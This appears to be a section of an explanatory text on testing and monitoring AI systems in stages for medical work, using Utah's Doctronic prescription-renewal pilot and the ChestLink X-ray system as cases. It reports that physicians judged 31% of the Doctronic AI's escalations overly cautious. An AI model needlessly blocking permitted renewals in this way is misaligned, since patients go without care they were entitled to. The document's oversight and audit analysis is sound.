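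## Testing the process in stages and monitoring it in use

Good records help the metformin clinic work out what went wrong after a bad renewal, but it would be better to know how often bad renewals get through before thousands of patients depend on the process. By giving the AI system more freedom one step at a time, the clinic can measure the values that the worked example only assumed, such as the share of errors pharmacists catch after a machine pass.

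### Four stages

At first, the AI system and the machine check process every real request, but their answers go into a file that the pharmacists don't see. The pharmacists decide as before, so nobody's treatment changes, and the clinic gets two separate judgments on each case. Where the judgments differ, a senior pharmacist goes back to the laboratory's report, and if necessary to the patient, to find out which was right. The clinic should do the same for a random sample of cases where they agree, because the mistyped 82 could make both judgments wrong.

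Next, a pharmacist approves every renewal before it goes out. This stage tests whether pharmacists still notice errors after seeing the machine's answer, which silent running can't test.

In the third stage, renewals that pass the check go straight to the pharmacy, and a pharmacist reviews all of them afterwards. The review has to be prompt. If it happens the same afternoon, the clinic can often cancel a mistaken renewal before the patient collects the tablets.

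Finally, pharmacists review only the flagged renewals and an audit sample, which is a random selection of those that passed.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Events that force a step back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Recorded facts match the laboratory's originals in a random sample, and experts have explained every disagreement | None, since nothing takes effect |
| Approval of every renewal | Pharmacists catch at least 80% of planted errors, and the highest plausible error rate among passed renewals is about 1% | A new AI model or record system |
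| Later review of every renewal | The highest plausible error rate is about 0.3% | A review comes too late to prevent serious harm |
| Audit samples | No further stage | Two or more errors in a monthly audit, or one serious injury that a reviewer would probably have prevented |

The numbers are only examples. Each clinic should choose its own before it sees any results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why a bad case doesn't count. If a problem affects only one drug, the clinic can step back for that drug alone.

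### How little a clean sample proves

Suppose a pharmacist reviews 250 renewals and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the errors are independent, the probability of a clean sample of n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

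p ≈ 3/n.

For 250 clean renewals, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%.

| Renewals reviewed without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Wrong renewals per 10,000 at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The first row also applies to the study of chest X-ray reports, in which all 100 translations were free of errors. If a hospital relied on that verifier for 20,000 reports a year, up to 600 of them could be mistranslated.

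A single error in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two errors raise it to about 6.3/n. The limit also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If pharmacists catch only 40% of planted errors and find no errors in 250 renewals, the limit is 3/(250 × 0.4), or 3%.

Requiring a sample with no errors can hold back a good system. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 renewals without an error, but a system with a true error rate of 0.05% would make at least one error in a sample of that size about 78% of the time. A larger sample with a few permitted errors is fairer, though it takes longer to collect.

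### How Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system take part legally in decisions about prescription renewals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic is a telehealth company with an AI chatbot and a network of physicians. The terms of the pilot are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months if the company followed the agreed procedure:

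1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
3. The AI asks about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or escalates the request to a physician.

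The original list had 192 drugs, including metformin, antidepressants, contraceptives and several blood thinners. Doctronic may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it to a Doctronic physician.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
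| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement requires reviews for only 250 patients in total, an average of 1.3 for each drug. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a much stricter requirement, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. That would mean 2,250 reviews across the nine classes on the list.

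An overall figure of 250 could conceal problems with the riskiest drugs. Five of the 192 are in the class for preventing blood clots. If patients were spread evenly across the drugs, only six or seven of the 250 would be taking one of those five. Seven clean renewals are compatible with a true error rate of about 35%. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small sample, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

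The agreement has no silent stage. Doctronic's proposal instead cites a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. These results are weak evidence about renewals, because diagnosing and treating urgent-care patients involves different decisions from renewing a long-term prescription.

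The agreement also lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set passing thresholds. It lets the state end the pilot at any time but doesn't list events that would return it to the previous phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before phase two, which leaves a lot of room for argument about when it has done so.

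### Rule checks and missing kidney results

Some of Doctronic's safeguards are ordinary rule checks. The drug must be on the approved list, the name on the label must match the patient's identity, and a newer prescription with a different dose triggers escalation. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, "hard stops" prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. For the medical decision, the AI applies guidelines, and another language model reviews every conversation. The agreement doesn't mention formal verification or a solver.

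Doctronic's AI asks about symptoms, so it would probably do better than the metformin clinic's program with the vomiting patient. It may do worse with the patient whose eGFR is 28, because it may not have the test result, and a patient who doesn't know that their kidneys have got worse can't report it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a Surescripts record doesn't reliably include laboratory results, and it gives metformin as an example of a drug for which kidney tests matter.

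The Office considered requiring access to each patient's full medical record, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage access and record why patients decline. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, and that the drug list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The first argument is reasonable, but the second is wrong about metformin, since the FDA's labelling calls for a kidney test at least once a year. The state could require a recent eGFR for metformin without requiring one for allergy tablets.

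The Office did propose conditions of this kind for other drugs. It wanted Doctronic to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. The AI would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel. Any "yes" would go to a physician, and current laboratory results would have to be on file.

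These conditions would be easy to express formally:

automatic renewal → laboratory results on file ∧ no bleeding ∧ no new interacting drug ∧ no planned procedure

A solver could then prove that no conversation, however persuasive, leads to an automatic renewal if any recorded answer rules it out. This safeguard would still depend on the patient's answers being true.

### Results from the first five months

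The state published results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

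For every 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend about 720 renewals, and the first physician would question about 65 of them. The AI would escalate the other 280 requests, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

Reports on the pilot also include a higher figure of 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* confirms it and defines it as the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians considered the renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed the case when the first didn't approve a renewal that the AI had recommended. Both physicians had doubts about the remaining 3%, or roughly 22 of every 1,000 requests.

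The 97% agreement rate is generous because the second review could only raise it. Second physicians reviewed only the renewals the first physician had disputed. If they had also reviewed the accepted renewals and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have accepted only about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

The physicians also worked with the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never learned about a kidney result of 28, the physicians could all agree with it and be wrong. The reviewers were Doctronic's own, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

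None of this shows that the AI is unsafe. Wanting another test doesn't mean that the renewal would have hurt anyone, and after about three months the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. An outside team that tried to defeat the safeguards found potential weaknesses, but the state considered them unlikely to harm ordinary users. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits at that point, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

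Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which escalations were too cautious. That could help patients, but the physicians' reviews of the old version wouldn't establish how often the tuned version approves renewals it should have escalated.

### The medical board's objections

In a letter of 20 April 2026 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every renewal needs a clinical reassessment, and warned that without one, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

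The state refused the next day. It replied that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It also invited the board to examine the data as they came in.

The state's reply is a good argument against stopping phase one, as long as the physicians have time to review each case properly. It answers the board's concern about later phases less well, because renewals will then take effect before any physician sees them. The American College of Physicians (2026) made this objection in June, arguing that agreement rates alone can't establish that the AI is safe to use independently. It asked for independently validated evidence before the state allows automatic renewals.

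Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, took a more favourable view in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), arguing that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". Many patients struggle to see a doctor, renewals give doctors unpaid work, and many long-term prescriptions hardly change.

Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports Mello's concerns about the pilot. There was little evidence about how well the system performed and no plan for an independent evaluation, and Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability. Patients who no longer need an appointment to renew a drug may also miss preventive care, since doctors use these visits to check for other problems.

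Mello also warns about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes or extends an approved system without facing the same scrutiny again. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) quotes Mello's view that most of the drugs now covered are low risk. That view could become outdated if Doctronic adds injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, as it hopes to do later.

The state has acted on several of these criticisms. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists an independent evaluation, better access to medical records, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug. The slides don't name the drug, but it seems likely to be flecainide.

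In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare still described the pilot as in phase one. The original 12-month agreement ended in October 2026 and could be extended once by up to 12 months, so the pilot's status may have changed since.

### Chest X-rays reported without a radiologist

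The Lithuanian company Oxipit sells ChestLink, a system that has already gone further than Utah's phase one. It looks for chest X-rays with no abnormalities and issues the final report on those by itself, while radiologists report the rest. ChestLink received European certification in 2022. Oxipit recommends that a hospital test it on old images, then run it under supervision, and then let it report alone, with people auditing its reports afterwards.

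In the best-known independent test, Plesner and colleagues ran ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals and compared its answers with those of specialist chest radiologists (*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, 2023). ChestLink wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (0.9%), including one of the 617 with critical findings. The radiologists' original reports had missed about 28% of the abnormal X-rays and 6.5% of the critical ones, though radiologists sometimes leave out trivial or long-standing findings on purpose.

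ChestLink was very cautious, clearing only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays. With the 10 mistakes included, it would have reported 130 images by itself. An auditor reading those reports would find an error in one in 13, or 7.7%, even though the system missed fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays. A hospital should plan its audit around the 7.7%. For critical findings, one error in 130 reports gives an upper limit of 4.7/130, or about 3.6%. That is a wide margin for a system whose reports get no prior review, so a hospital would still need a much larger supervised trial of its own.

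### Audits in routine use

Utah's final phase sets the audit's size as a percentage of renewals, but an audit's reliability depends mainly on how many cases it reviews. Suppose the metformin clinic's check passes 800 renewals a month, and 0.3% of these are wrong. The clinic investigates whenever an audit finds two or more errors. The table shows how often it would investigate if the error rate stayed at 0.3%, and if it rose to 2%.

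| Renewals audited each month | Chance of an alarm at 0.3% | Chance of an alarm at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (5% of those that passed) | Under 1% | 19% |
| 150 (19% of those that passed) | 8% | 80% |

In any given month, the larger audit would usually detect the change that the smaller one would usually miss, with about one false alarm a year. At five minutes each, 150 audits take twelve and a half hours a month, which seems manageable for a clinic of this size. A clinic with only 100 renewals a month would have to audit them all or combine its results with those of similar clinics.

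The auditor should compare each eGFR with the laboratory's report and also phone some of the patients. The clinic can also audit high-risk renewals separately, but it should leave those results out of its estimate of the overall error rate. A smaller random sample of blocked renewals would show how many patients are going without a drug they should have.

Auditors miss errors too, so the clinic should plant errors in the audit as well as in ordinary review, and use the share that auditors catch to correct its estimate of the error rate.

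Overrides can reveal problems sooner than an audit. The clinic should count them each month by rule and by pharmacist. It should look into any rule that most pharmacists start to override, and any pharmacist whose overrides fall to zero while colleagues with similar patients still make them. A change of staff or a flu season can also shift the numbers, so managers should read the cases before drawing conclusions.

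### When the rules or the AI model change

Formal rules make some changes much easier to check. Suppose a new guideline raises the eGFR limit for metformin from 30 to 45. A solver can compare the old rules with the new ones and prove that they give different answers exactly when

30 ≤ eGFR < 45.

The clinic can then find every patient in that range and have an expert consider what the change would mean for them. It doesn't need to repeat the tests for patients outside the range, as long as the software that reads the records hasn't changed.

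Nothing comparable exists for a new AI model, which may make different mistakes where the rules offer no protection. It may also be worse at extracting facts from notes, even if it scores higher on general benchmarks. The clinic therefore has to measure the model's performance again.

| Change | What the clinic should repeat |
|---|---|
| New edition of a guideline | Compare the old and new rules, have experts approve every difference, and rerun the test cases |
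| New AI model, or new instructions to the same model | Return to silent running, then to approval of every renewal |
| New laboratory or record system | Compare a random sample of extracted facts with the originals, including their units |
| A rule corrected after repeated overrides | Have experts approve the new wording, and look for conflicts with the other rules |
| New drug | Start that drug at the first stage |
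| New review screen or heavier workload | Measure again how many planted errors pharmacists catch |

Experts should also reapprove the whole set of rules at a fixed interval, perhaps every year. New research can make a rule doubtful before any guideline changes, as the Scottish study of stopping metformin might. If the experts keep the rule, the clinic should record that they considered the research.

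Vendors sometimes update a hosted AI model without the customer noticing. The clinic's contract should require notice of every change and, if possible, let the clinic keep using the old version while it tests the new one. The clinic can also run the same few hundred past renewals through the system every night. A few answers may vary by chance, but if many change at once and the clinic hasn't altered anything, it should go back to having pharmacists review every renewal until the vendor explains what happened.
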